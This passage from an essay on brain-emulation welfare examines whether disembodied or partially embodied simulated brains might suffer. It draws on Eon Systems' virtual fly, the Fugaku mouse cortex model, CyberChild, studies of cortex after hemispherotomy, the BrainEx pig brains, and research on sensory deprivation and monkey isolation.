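Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, described the 2024 model as having "motor outputs with nowhere to go" in an announcement reproduced in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*. In March 2026 the company, where Shiu now works, connected those outputs to a simulated body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how.

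The body is a published model, NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics engine calculates the forces on it and what it touches. The program exchanges signals between the brain and the body every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. Eon Systems concedes that this may be too slow for some behaviours.

In grooming, for example, the loop starts when virtual dust settles on the fly's antennae. The program makes the antennae's touch-sensing neurons fire in the brain model, and the activity spreads through the copied wiring to a few descending neurons, which in a living fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. The program reads how active these neurons are and passes the result to a controller, separate software that turns a general command such as "groom" into movements of particular joints. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, the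 program works out what the fly would now sense, and the cycle repeats.

Taste works the same way. When a leg or the proboscis touches virtual sugar, the program drives the sugar-sensing neurons, and the brain's response makes the fly turn, slow down or feed. For vision, another published model predicts how the fly's visual neurons would respond to the scene, and the program copies this activity into the matching neurons of the brain model. Eon Systems calls the result somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

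In the company's video, the fly follows invisible taste cues toward food, stops to groom as dust builds up, then walks on and eats. The brain's activity now affects which touch and taste signals it receives next, which was impossible in 2024. Grooming, for example, gives the fly some means of ending an irritation.

The simulated fly cannot escape a threat. A dark shape that grows rapidly, as an approaching predator would, activates the brain model's escape neurons, which signal the body to flee. The body stays where it is because the engineers had not yet given it an escape response. This is probably just an unfinished feature in a fly model this simple, but a mouse emulation with the same gap would be in the position of a mouse that sees a predator and cannot run.

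### How much of the behaviour came from the brain

The controllers produce most of what a viewer sees. Engineers trained the walking controller to imitate the gait of real flies, so it can already coordinate six legs. The brain model supplies only a few signals. Two types of descending neuron steer, another sets the forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in groups. Eon Systems compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

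A lifelike walk is therefore no evidence of a lifelike brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly, which walks and flies along complex paths. The artificial neural network that controls it was trained on recordings of fly movement and does not copy any fly's wiring. Someone who judged the two flies by their movements could easily mistake this one for the fly with a simulated brain.

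Eon's staff also set by hand how strongly a stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how sharply a given firing rate turns the fly, and they admit that these choices were somewhat arbitrary. An amateur programmer who tried to rebuild the fly describes the consequences in *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*. The programmer first thought that sensing sugar drove the fly forward, as though it had chosen to approach the food, and was disappointed to find that it didn't. Repeating the 2024 shuffling test with the body attached would be one way to measure the brain's contribution. If a fly with scrambled wiring still walked to the food and ate, the behavior would be due to the controllers and the hand-set links.

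The publicity was less careful than the technical account. In remarks quoted by Futurism, Wissner-Gross called the fly "a copy of a biological brain" and insisted that it was not an animation. Critics called the video misleading. The announcement also credits the brain model with 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour. This figure matches the result of one experiment, in which Shiu and colleagues activated 106 cell types in living flies and the model had correctly predicted for 101 of them whether the proboscis would extend. Most of those correct predictions were that it would not. Excluding that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

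Eon acknowledges in its post that the model largely lacks internal states, hormones and learning. A living fly's response to a taste depends on how hungry and aroused it is, whether it has mated and what it has recently sensed. The virtual fly responds to sugar the same way before and after a meal.

These gaps may protect the fly's welfare, because a model that lacks hunger cannot suffer from it. But this protection exists because the brain model is crude, and engineers will try to make the mouse model more accurate. A faithful mouse emulation would include the neurons that track hunger, and if it had no simulated gut or blood, those neurons would receive no signals from the body.

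This is a reason to doubt Wissner-Gross's claim, also quoted by Futurism, that after the fly a mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". Eon's fly ate even though Eon had left out hunger, but a mouse emulation without the body's needs would lack much of what a mouse's brain is for.

There are also practical doubts about Eon's plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. When The Decoder reported the plan, Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for the link to the body, which was the new part. In May 2026 the Allen Institute still described mouse models as covering only certain regions, such as 230,000 neurons from a column of the visual cortex. The clearest progress since March has been in flies. Eon had said that adding the nerve cord to its model would be useful, and the maps of the whole nervous system published in June and September now include it. With the cord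 in the model, modellers could replace part of the trained controller with copied wiring.

### A mouse cortex at rest

The mouse cortex simulation with nearly ten million neurons has no body. Teams led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo ran it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and presented it in November 2025. It covers the whole cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, and according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* it has 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Neulite, the simulation software's website, gives the count as nine million neurons, about 13% of those in a mouse brain.

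The mouse cortex model's neurons are far more detailed than the fly model's, with hundreds of compartments each, according to GeekWire. Fugaku, one of the world's fastest machines, can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second, roughly 4,000 times the estimate for simulating an entire mouse brain with simple neurons. Even so, GeekWire reports that a simulated second took up to 32 seconds to compute. At that rate, an hour of computing would produce a little under two minutes of cortical activity. The computing required will by itself limit how long anyone runs such a model, but it won't limit models with simpler neurons.

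The simulation leaves out the sense organs and most of the brain, including the thalamus and the brainstem. In a living mouse, nearly everything the cortex receives from the eyes, ears and skin comes through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the brainstem helps keep the cortex awake.

The Allen Institute describes the simulated cortex as being in a resting state. Neither its announcement nor University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) explains what replaced the missing thalamus, brainstem and senses. This significant omission makes the model's condition harder to judge, because "resting" describes the cortex's activity but not what produces it. Its neurons may be keeping each other active, or a program may be feeding them invented signals. Living cortex that surgeons have cut off from its inputs tends to fall into a rhythm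 resembling deep sleep.

Other teams have been more explicit. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* simulates one hemisphere of the mouse cortex and sends random input into layer 4, where many of the fibres from the thalamus end. Random input was enough to study waves of activity that travel across the cortex, which was the team's aim. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a model of part of the rat cortex, with a separate step to compensate for input from missing brain areas. With this step, the model's activity resembled that of a living animal, and the team could reproduce five published studies of rodent sensory cortex.

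Adjusting the substitute input until the neurons fire at normal rates makes a model more realistic in one respect, but it also means that normal firing rates no longer show that the brain is in a normal situation. An inspector who compared the recordings with those of a healthy mouse might find nothing wrong, even though the model had never received any input from sight, sound or touch.

Arkhipov hopes to go on to simulate the entire mouse brain. A model that includes the thalamus and brainstem would produce their signals itself, but modelers would still have to invent the signals from the nerves of the eyes, skin, lungs and gut. These invented signals may matter more, because random input to the nerves of the gut stands in for the state of a body, rather than for another part of the brain as it does in a model of the cortex alone.

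Both institutions suggest simulating Alzheimer's disease and watching how seizures spread, and they present this as a safe way to test treatments. It is safe for patients and spares living mice. But if a successor to this model were a sentient emulation, giving it epilepsy would be the kind of experiment that Sandberg's rule is meant to restrict. Size may not be an obstacle to building such a successor. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses, nearly 4,000 times as many as in the Fugaku cortex.

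### A small network with needs

Size may be a poor guide to which models deserve concern. Rodney Cotterill, of the Technical University of Denmark, built a far smaller network and gave it the simulated body of an infant. The simulation, described in *CyberChild* (Cotterill, 2003), has two senses, hearing and touch, and muscles for making sounds, feeding and controlling the bladder. Its pain receptors respond to a full bladder, an unchanged nappy, and a nearly empty stomach when blood sugar is also low.

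According to Gamez's (2008) thesis on machine consciousness, activity uses up the infant's blood glucose, and milk restores it. The milk then turns into simulated urine, which fills the bladder and increases the discomfort. CyberChild can lift a feeding bottle to its mouth and tense its bladder muscle, but to survive it also has to let a human operator know what it needs. If its blood glucose falls to zero, the program counts it as dead.

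The network's areas are named after parts of the brain, such as the thalamus, hippocampus and amygdala, and their connections follow known anatomy. Each area has only about 20 units, and each unit is either on or off and stands for a group of neurons. Cotterill wanted to find the basis of consciousness, and perhaps to produce it. He planned to look for signs of it, such as the infant acquiring new reflexes or changing how it communicated with the operator. In 2003 he reported no sign of consciousness so far, though he saw no fundamental reason why it could not develop. He died in 2007, and Gamez thought it unlikely that anyone would continue the project.

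Sandberg has worried in print about CyberChild. He regards it as, in a sense, more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, a University of Waterloo model with 2.5 million neurons that solves problems with almost no body. The functionalist view of pain partly supports this judgement. CyberChild's hunger signal arises when it lacks something it needs, makes it cry and feed, and stops when it gets milk. This is much of the role that hunger plays in a baby. The Fugaku cortex has at least tens of thousands of times more neurons than CyberChild, but no signal that plays this role.

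But a thermostat also detects a lack and acts until it is met, and few people think a thermostat suffers. Calling a variable "pain" doesn't make it painful, and 20 on-off units are far simpler than an amygdala. More plausibly, feeling requires both a body with needs and a brain of some complexity. If so, CyberChild probably felt nothing because its brain was too simple, while a large model of the cortex might feel little because it has no needs. A mouse emulation with a simulated body would have both the needs and the complexity.

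CyberChild also shows that anyone who simulates a body has a duty to look after it. If the operator left the program running over lunch, the infant's glucose would fall and its pain receptors would fire until it died. Engineers who add a stomach to a mouse emulation must also keep it supplied with food, including overnight.

### Four substitutes for a body

"No body" can thus refer to several technical arrangements. In three of them, the brain model's activity cannot affect its input.

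| Substitute | What reaches the brain model | Can the model's output change it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | No | The 2024 fly brain before stimulation |
| Artificial noise | Spikes at random times | No | The mouse hemisphere with random input to layer 4 |
| Replayed recordings | Activity recorded earlier in a living animal | No | Benchmarks that give a model past recordings |
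| Partial loop | A few senses, from a simulated body | Yes, for those senses | Eon's fly, CyberChild |

A lack of sensory input is harmless in the fly model because its neurons then stop firing. Many neurons in a mouse's brain fire without any input, so a faithful emulation of a mouse brain would stay active without sensory input, and the missing signals from its lungs or blood vessels might alarm it.

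The effect of artificial noise depends heavily on which nerves receive it. Most pain fibres in a healthy animal are nearly silent at rest, while many touch and balance fibres are active. An engineer who sent random spikes to every incoming nerve at the same average rate would drive the pain fibres far above their normal level. Judging from living animals, this could be much worse than sending no signals, and the engineer might do it simply because setting one rate is easier than setting thousands. Matching each type of nerve to its own resting rate would remove this danger, but the signals would still be meaningless, with no relation between those from the skin and those from the eyes.

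Recordings avoid that confusion because the signals come from one animal in one place. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the first standard benchmarks for brain models. These give a model the wiring and past recordings, then score how well it predicts the activity that follows. Engineers could extend this by playing sensory signals recorded from a living mouse into an emulation throughout its run. The signals would be coherent, but the emulation could not influence them. If it tried to turn left where the mouse had turned right, it would see and feel itself turning right. It would also inherit the mouse's circumstances, so recordings from a mouse with its head clamped might replay the experience of restraint.

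The main advantage of a partial loop is that it gives the brain some control, but its effect on welfare depends on which parts of it the engineers have finished. Simulated skin without working legs gives the brain irritation it can't relieve, and a stomach without food gives it hunger it can't satisfy. It would therefore be sensible to give an emulation the means of ending an unpleasant signal before giving it the signal.

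One run can also combine several substitutes. Eon's fly has loops for taste and touch, visual activity that comes from a separate model and hardly affects its behaviour, and nothing in place of hunger signals. A committee that had to approve a mouse emulation would need to know which substitute, if any, was used for each group of nerves, because "disembodied" could mean that the pain fibres were silent or that they were firing at random.

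## Living cortex cut off from the body

A brain model can be active without being awake. Neurons fire during deep sleep and under anaesthesia, yet people woken from these states often report experiencing nothing. If a brain without a body tends to enter a similar state, a disembodied emulation may be at much less risk of suffering than a conscious mouse in the same position. Nobody has tested this on an emulation, so the evidence has to come from living tissue that has lost some of its normal connections.

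### Half a brain, disconnected

Hemispherotomy is an operation for children whose severe epilepsy starts in one damaged side of the brain and does not respond to drugs. Surgeons cut the fibres that join the diseased cortex to the other hemisphere and to the structures beneath it, including the thalamus and brainstem, so that seizures cannot spread. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply, because removing the tissue causes more complications. In some patients the disconnected cortex still gets signals from the nerves of smell. Otherwise it gets no signals from outside, and it cannot move any part of the body.

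The child can still say how he or she feels, using the other hemisphere, but the disconnected half has no way to report whether it feels anything. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) studied the electrical activity of the disconnected cortex instead. They used recordings from ten children treated at a hospital in Milan. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. Each child had worn 19 scalp electrodes while awake, once in the year before surgery and once between 7 and 35 months after it.

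The team measured how the power of the signal, $P$, falls as its frequency, $f$, rises. The fall roughly follows a power law,

$$P(f) \propto f^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$, the spectral exponent, is negative. If $\beta$ were −1, the signal would have ten times as much power at 1 cycle a second as at 10. If it were −2, it would have a hundred times as much. Deep sleep and general anaesthesia make the exponent more negative, because slow waves come to dominate the signal. The exponent also tracks consciousness in some people who cannot show it, such as those who dream under the anaesthetic ketamine.

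After surgery, the exponent of the disconnected cortex became more negative in all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared it with recordings of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a daytime session. The average value for the disconnected cortex fell between those for the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep, when vivid dreams are less common. Nine of the ten values lay outside the range for healthy, awake children. Recordings from each child's other hemisphere resembled those of an awake brain.

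The hemisphere that looked awake had also lost its links to the other hemisphere, but it had kept those to the thalamus and brainstem. The slow waves therefore probably come from the loss of signals from these deeper regions. In ordinary sleep, slow waves appear when the brainstem's activating systems send the cortex less of the chemicals that keep it aroused, and the operation seems to produce a similar state that lasts for years. But the waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's, and there were no spindles, the brief bursts of faster waves that depend on the thalamus.

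When physiologists isolate a smaller slab of an animal's cortex, it also produces slow waves, and very small slabs fall silent for long periods between bursts of firing. Colombo and colleagues regard slow waves as the default activity of cortex. If they are right, a faithful emulation of the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that researchers have already reconstructed would probably be silent much of the time if nobody stimulated it.

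### Whether the disconnected half could be aware

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) asked whether tissue like this might still have experiences. They define an island of awareness as a conscious state that sensory input does not shape and that movement cannot express. They considered disconnected hemispheres, brains kept alive outside the skull, and brain organoids. A conscious emulation without a body would also fit this definition. All three later worked with Colombo on the study of the ten children.

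A disconnected hemisphere is a stronger candidate for consciousness than an organoid, because it developed in a child who saw, moved and felt things, whereas an organoid has never been part of an animal that did. An emulation of an adult mouse's brain would be like the hemisphere in this respect, because its wiring would be copied from a brain that had spent its life in a body.

Brain scans gave some support to the idea. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) scanned two children after the operation with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow (*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*). The disconnected side had less blood flow than normal, but its activity was still organised into networks. A computer classifier matched the pattern most closely to that of patients in a minimally conscious state, who show faint and intermittent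 signs of awareness.

*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* reports that the disconnected side also keeps its default-mode network, a group of regions that becomes active when people daydream or reflect. This doesn't show that the hemisphere is daydreaming because, as Scientific American points out, these networks largely survive in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and blood flow is only an indirect measure of what neurons are doing.

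The electrical evidence deserves more weight, and it suggests little or no awareness. During slow waves, neurons repeatedly fall silent together, which interrupts the complex exchanges of signals that many researchers think consciousness requires. People who wake from non-REM sleep are also less likely to report a dream if such waves dominated just before they woke.

Even so, a sleeping brain is sometimes conscious. Colombo and colleagues cite studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep. Depending on the study, people reported a dream after 12% to 45% of awakenings and no experience after 22% to 50%. Often they felt they had been dreaming but could not say what about. For the deepest stage alone, a large survey found that people reported no experience in about 70% of cases. If a disconnected cortex were like a deeply sleeping brain in this respect, it would have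 some experience about 30% of the time.

That figure is probably too high for a disconnected cortex. One type of slow wave seems to reflect bursts of arousal from the thalamus and brainstem, and sleepers more often report dreams when these waves occur. A disconnected cortex cannot receive these bursts. Its waves look more like another type, which arises within the cortex and predicts reports of no experience, though the team would need more electrodes to confirm that the waves are of this type.

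There are other reasons not to treat the result as proof. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have strong slow waves but are plainly conscious. Scalp electrodes can miss a small active region when everything around it looks asleep. Activity in the children's damaged cortex was already somewhat slower than on the healthy side before surgery, so the operation may not account for all of the slowing. The team also left out every stretch of recording with epileptic discharges, so its findings describe only the quiet background. The disconnected cortex might be in quite a different state during a discharge.

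### A pig's brain that nobody let wake up

The pig brains in BrainEx are a better stand-in for a whole brain without a body than a hemisphere without its brainstem. BrainEx is a system that researchers at Yale built to restore circulation after death. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) describe taking the brains from pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected the arteries to a pump and circulated a blood substitute for six hours. The preparation included everything above the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, so the cortex was still attached to the thalamus.

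Many functions came back. Blood vessels widened in response to a drug, the brain consumed oxygen and glucose, and fewer cells showed signs of dying than in untreated brains. But electrodes on the brain's surface recorded no organised activity during the six hours.

The blood substitute contained drugs that stop neurons from firing, so this result doesn't show that a whole brain loses organised activity when it loses its body. The team also cut thin slices from the hippocampus, a region needed for memory. Preparing the slices washed out the drugs, and the neurons could then fire. Vrselja and colleagues think the drugs may explain why the slices were active and the whole brain was not. But the brains had also gone four hours without oxygen, which may have done enough damage to prevent organised activity even without the drugs, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

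The team kept anaesthetic ready during the experiments and planned to give it, or cool the brain, if organised signals appeared, because a revived brain might suffer. According to Medical Xpress' *Scientists restore some functions in a pig's brain hours after death* (2019), everyone had agreed in advance that work on reviving such activity would first need clear ethical standards and oversight. The law required much less, and because the pigs were already dead, the project did not need oversight from Yale's animal research committee. An emulation laboratory working from a dead mouse's brain would be in a similar position under the European directive.

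The Yale team took these precautions even though it had a much weaker reason to expect awareness than the makers of a good mouse emulation would have. The pigs' brains had been dead for hours and were full of drugs that can stop neurons from firing. The team still treated the first organised signal as a reason to intervene, whereas engineers who saw one in an emulation would probably welcome it as a sign of progress.

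### Mice that never grew a cortex

The argument so far has assumed that an animal's welfare depends on its cortex. A study by Sergiu Pașca's team at Stanford, published in *Nature* on 16 September 2026, gives some reason to question this. The team engineered mice to lack nearly all of their cortex so that human brain tissue would have room to grow there (The Transmitter, *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex*, 2026). They compared the engineered mice that received no human tissue with those that did and with ordinary mice.

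According to *Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026), the engineered mice were missing about 98% of their cortex and hippocampus but could still walk and explore. Pașca told WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) that the mice moved well, and that nobody looking at them could tell that half their brain volume was missing. Closer testing found subtle deficits in fine movement, short-term memory and social behaviour, according to Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*.

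The memory problems were clearest in a Y-shaped maze, which tests whether a mouse remembers where it has just been. Ordinary mice and those with human grafts did better than chance, but mice without a cortex did not. The mice without a cortex also did badly at trace conditioning, in which an animal must learn that a signal predicts an event after a short gap.

Whether such a mouse can suffer depends on which theory of consciousness is true. Farahany and Seth note that most current theories hold that consciousness in mammals depends on the cortex. If so, the mouse may feel nothing while it explores. Its failure at trace conditioning slightly supports this view, because researchers have linked that kind of learning to consciousness in other animals. But some theories hold that the brainstem and other lower structures are enough for basic experiences. If they are right, the mouse might be as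 hungry or frightened as any other mouse but remember less of it.

The experiment can't settle the disagreement, because walking around doesn't prove that an animal feels anything. But it matters to people who base their belief that mice can suffer on how mice behave, since much of that behaviour needs very little cortex. European law already protects fish, which have no cortex like a mammal's. A legislator who accepted that protection could not easily exempt a mouse emulation on the grounds that its cortex didn't work.

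An emulation copied from an ordinary adult might cope much worse with a missing or error-filled cortex than these engineered mice did. The mice lacked a cortex from before birth, and Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute told WYSO that they had developed other strategies using the parts that remained. The emulation would have had no chance to do this, and its lower structures would still be wired to rely on a healthy cortex.

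Results from the mice with human grafts suggest that a badly organised cortex could even be worse than none. These mice spent less time in the centre of a dark enclosure than the ordinary mice or those without a cortex, and researchers usually interpret avoiding the centre as a sign of anxiety. Their grafts were immature, and waves of activity swept across the whole graft in about a tenth of a second. This disordered activity may have disturbed the brain structures below. But the difference could also come from the transplant operation or from something peculiar to human cells, so it is only weak evidence about damaged emulations. It is still a reason not to assume that emulating more of a brain always makes the emulation better off.

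### Waking an emulation

None of these experiments involved a computer model, so we can only infer what they imply for emulations. The hemispherotomy results apply most directly to models of the cortex alone, such as the one that ran on Fugaku. If such a model were faithful and nobody stimulated it, it would probably settle into slow waves, and if it could feel anything, it would probably feel little. This assumes that the model includes whatever makes real neurons fall silent together. Simplified neurons might never fire, or might fire in a pattern that no living cortex shows.

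The evidence from the ten children is much less reassuring about a whole-brain emulation. The hemisphere that stayed awake was still connected to the thalamus and brainstem, which kept it awake, and a whole-brain emulation has both. Taking away its body would remove the signals from its skin, lungs and gut but leave much of the machinery that keeps a cortex awake. The emulation might therefore be fully awake with nothing to see or touch.

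If engineers copy the brainstem's wiring but leave out the chemicals it uses to arouse the cortex, as a simple model might, the cortex could show the slow waves of sleep in an otherwise complete emulation. But circuits in the brainstem might still be responding to the absence of breath, and on theories that locate basic feelings there, this could be enough for suffering. Slow waves in the cortex are therefore reassuring only if feeling requires a working cortex.

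In either case, the sleep-like state would probably not last, because engineers would take it for a fault. They usually fit and test an emulation with recordings from an awake mouse, so an emulation full of slow waves would fail those tests even if every connection were correct. The obvious remedy is to add drive, extra excitation that makes all the neurons more likely to fire.

An engineer can easily do this in the simple neuron model by adding a constant drive $D$ to the input $I_i(t)$ of every neuron. A neuron that receives no spikes then settles at $V_{\text{rest}} + D$ instead of its normal resting voltage, $V_{\text{rest}}$. In the 2024 fly model, a neuron rests 7 millivolts below its threshold and needs nearly simultaneous spikes through about 160 synapses to fire. With a drive of 5 millivolts, it would rest only 2 millivolts below, and about 45 synapses would be enough. With a drive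 above 7 millivolts, every neuron would fire repeatedly without receiving any spikes. The engineer would fit $D$ like any other parameter, and in a model of the cortex, a suitable value might replace slow waves with the continuous, irregular firing of a waking brain.

But this adjustment may make the emulation conscious, if it can be conscious at all. The best reason to think that a disconnected hemisphere feels little is that its activity looks like deep sleep. An engineer who raises the drive until an emulation's activity looks awake removes that reason, while the emulation still has no body or any way to act. Silence or slow waves may be disappointing, but they are probably much safer for the emulation than activity that closely matches an awake mouse's.

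Activity that looks awake may be superficial. Random spikes could give a cortex the spectral exponent of a waking brain without the organised exchanges that real waking involves. This is a fair objection to crude input, but it weakens as the model improves. An engineer who got the exponent right would still see that the regions didn't respond to one another as they do in a mouse, and would keep adjusting the model until they did.

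The objection also shows why these measures become less useful once engineers fit a model to them. The spectral exponent is evidence about consciousness in a patient partly because nobody has adjusted the patient's brain to produce a particular value. Engineers may have adjusted an emulation to do so, and a team under pressure to prove that its model was unconscious could tune the exponent toward a value typical of unconsciousness.

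Colombo and colleagues suggest a more reliable test, in which researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record how the activity spreads. This can reveal consciousness even in a brain with strong slow waves. The test would be easier to run on an emulation, because engineers could run the same checkpoint with and without a pulse and compare every neuron, but the result would be harder to interpret. Bayne and colleagues had proposed measuring the complexity of activity in possible islands of awareness. In reply, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a letter from the Belgian research group GIGA-Consciousness, questioned whether a complex pattern shows awareness or only complexity. The question is more pressing for software, because nobody has a conscious example to compare with.

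Dreams suggest that an emulation whose activity looks awake might have experiences even with no input. A dreaming person takes in very little from the room and hardly moves, yet can be terrified. But a dreamer still has a heart, lungs and gut, so dreams show only that experience can continue without much sight, sound or movement. Whether it can continue without any body is unknown. If it can, an emulation's dreams would presumably draw on the life of the mouse it came from, which may have spent some of its last weeks with its head clamped under a microscope.

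Engineers could avoid some of this risk by finding as many wiring errors as possible before they add any drive. To do this, they could record the mouse asleep and under anaesthesia as well as awake, and check the model against the sleep and anaesthesia recordings first. Some faults would show up only in an awake-like model, so this would reduce risky runs but not eliminate them. In BrainEx, a reasonable precedent, the Yale team learned a good deal about blood flow, metabolism and individual neurons from brains that never showed organised activity, and it had countermeasures ready in case any appeared.

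## Animals and people deprived of sensation, company or bodily signals

A brain can stay awake after losing most of its sensory input. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) cites experiments on cats in which surgeons cut the pathways that carry sensation up through the brainstem but spared its arousal system. These cats did not become constantly drowsy, unlike cats whose upper brain was cut off from the rest of the brainstem. A mouse emulation with a working brainstem might stay awake too. If it can feel anything, the best guide to what it would feel comes from people and animals who lost sensation or company while awake.

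### Students in a cubicle

Doane's thesis came out of a research programme that began at McGill University in Montreal in 1951 under the psychologist Donald Hebb. According to Zubek's *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (1972), Hebb's group wanted to understand brainwashing and why people who watch radar screens for hours stop paying attention.

Doane paid 13 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a small, lit cubicle for three to six days. They wore translucent masks that let in light but no shapes, cotton gloves, and cardboard cuffs that reached from the elbow past the fingertips. Fans and an air conditioner masked other sounds. The students took off the gloves and cuffs to eat and use the toilet but kept the masks on. Beforehand, Doane showed volunteers the cubicle, turned away any who doubted they could stand it, and told the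 rest they could leave if they found it intolerable.

Nine of the 13 students saw things that were not there. They usually saw patches of light or simple patterns first, and some later saw objects, people or landscapes. The first images appeared after about 31 hours on average, but one student reported them after half an hour and another only after 55 hours. Physical discomfort made the images stronger. When the masks came off, all 13 said the room looked wrong in some way. Many saw straight lines bend or objects drift, though most of these distortions wore off within 20 minutes.

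The mask seems to have contributed more to the hallucinations than the cubicle did. Doane asked four other students to wear it while they walked about, talked and listened to the radio. Two of them also hallucinated, and one of the two first did so during a walk outdoors. When Doane moved five hallucinating students from blank light into complete darkness, their images became more vivid for a few minutes. Within two hours, the images had disappeared in three of the students and faded greatly in the other two.

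Other laboratories could not reproduce the most dramatic of these results. Zubek's laboratory at the University of Manitoba isolated people for up to 14 days and found no profound distortions of vision afterwards. How many people hallucinated depended heavily on what researchers counted as a hallucination. In one study that Zubek reviews, 71 people spent three days in sensory deprivation, and 74% said they had seen lights, spots, patterns or objects. The figure fell to 23% when the researchers counted only images that the person could not control, and to 2% when they also required the image to have seemed real, at least at first.

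Later research gave better support to less spectacular effects. Studies with standard questionnaires confirmed that isolated people become restless and irritable. After a week of diffuse light and steady noise, Zubek's subjects did worse at arithmetic, reasoning and several other tests. A week of darkness and silence lowered only scores for remembering and recognising nonsense syllables. Zubek also found that people hallucinated less often in darkness and silence.

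These results suggest that meaningless input can be worse than very little input. An engineer whose mouse emulation has no simulated eyes might send random spikes down the optic nerve to keep the visual cortex firing at its normal rate. If the students' results apply to mice, simulating a dark room would be kinder. A living retina keeps sending spikes in the dark, so the engineer should not leave the optic nerve silent and would need recordings from mice in darkness to set the right level of activity.

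### When less input is pleasant

Zubek describes a stricter method, in which people wearing only an opaque mask lay submerged in slowly flowing water at 34.5°C and tried not to move. Nobody could stand it for more than about eight hours. In flotation therapy, a similar experience now offered for pleasure, people lie in a dark, quiet pool of warm water, salty enough to hold them up, usually for about an hour. In studies of people with anxiety disorders, many have felt less anxious afterwards. They knew they were being treated, so their expectations may explain part of the benefit. Still, this improvement would be surprising if reduced sensation were harmful in itself.

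One explanation is how long the deprivation lasts. An hour in the dark is restful, and the McGill students took more than a day, on average, to start hallucinating. A debugging run that simulates a few seconds of a mouse's life would end long before boredom or monotony could affect the emulation. Sensory deprivation is therefore mainly a concern for runs that last hours or days of simulated time.

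Choice is another factor. A person in a flotation tank can get out, and so could the students, who had also passed Doane's selection. Even so, two of the 13 came out before the shortest agreed stay of three days. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of choice by giving one group an exit and denying it to another in otherwise identical conditions. Myers, Murphy and Smith, in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, concluded after a four-day experiment sponsored by the US Army that the effects seemed to depend on many conditions besides the isolation itself. Choice probably does matter, though, because people who can leave know that the experience will end and can end it if it becomes unbearable. A mouse emulation could not end its run, and nobody could explain to it that the run would last only ten minutes.

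People in flotation tanks often say that they notice their heartbeat and breathing more than usual, because there is so little else to notice. Flotation removes most signals from outside the body but leaves the internal signals that it is warm, fed and breathing. It therefore provides good evidence that a short run in a simulated dark room is safe, but very little evidence about a run without a simulated heart.

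### Monkeys raised alone

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, ran the best-known experiments on the loss of company. *Total social isolation in monkeys* (Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow, 1965) reported on rhesus monkeys that had grown up alone. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* distinguishes total isolation, in which a caged infant cannot see, hear, smell or touch any other monkey, from partial isolation, in which it can see, hear and smell others but not touch them.

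Monkeys kept in total isolation for their first six to twelve months suffered severe and lasting damage. They huddled and rocked, avoided other monkeys or attacked them, and mostly failed to mate. Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow's Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact* adds that they stared blankly and mutilated themselves, and that some refused food after their release and died. They had enough food, light and warmth in isolation and were physically healthy there, so the lack of company was enough to cause this damage.

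Harlow's results are a poor guide to an emulation of an adult monkey. The infants he isolated never learned to live with others, whereas the emulation's brain would come from an animal that had. Lecture notes from Columbia University state that isolation after 18 months of age did not have the same consequences. The damage may also be less permanent than Harlow first thought. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)* recounts that he and Stephen Suomi placed four males that had spent six months in isolation with younger, normally raised females. After six months together, the males' social behaviour resembled that of ordinary monkeys. Harlow and another colleague had similar results with monkeys isolated for a year.

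Studies of adults moved from a group to a cage of their own are more relevant. *Recognising depression in non-human primates* describes a study in which 12 macaques were moved indoors alone and 12 with a companion, for eight days at a time. The first time, solitary and paired animals hunched equally often, though the solitary ones slept less. The macaques then spent two weeks back in their old group before being moved again. This time, the solitary animals hunched more and moved about less. No animal showed enough signs for long enough to meet the criteria for depression. In another study, 55% of adult males housed alone hunched, a significantly higher proportion than among those housed in pairs. *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys* reports that such behaviour continued throughout the first two weeks alone.

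Adult monkeys suffer when they lose their companions, even though they have already learned their social skills, but the effect is milder than in infants and takes days to appear. An observer could also easily mistake it for calm. *Social housing status impacts rhesus monkeys' affective responding* reports that monkeys that lived alone took food from beside frightening objects more quickly than other monkeys did and showed less emotion while doing so.

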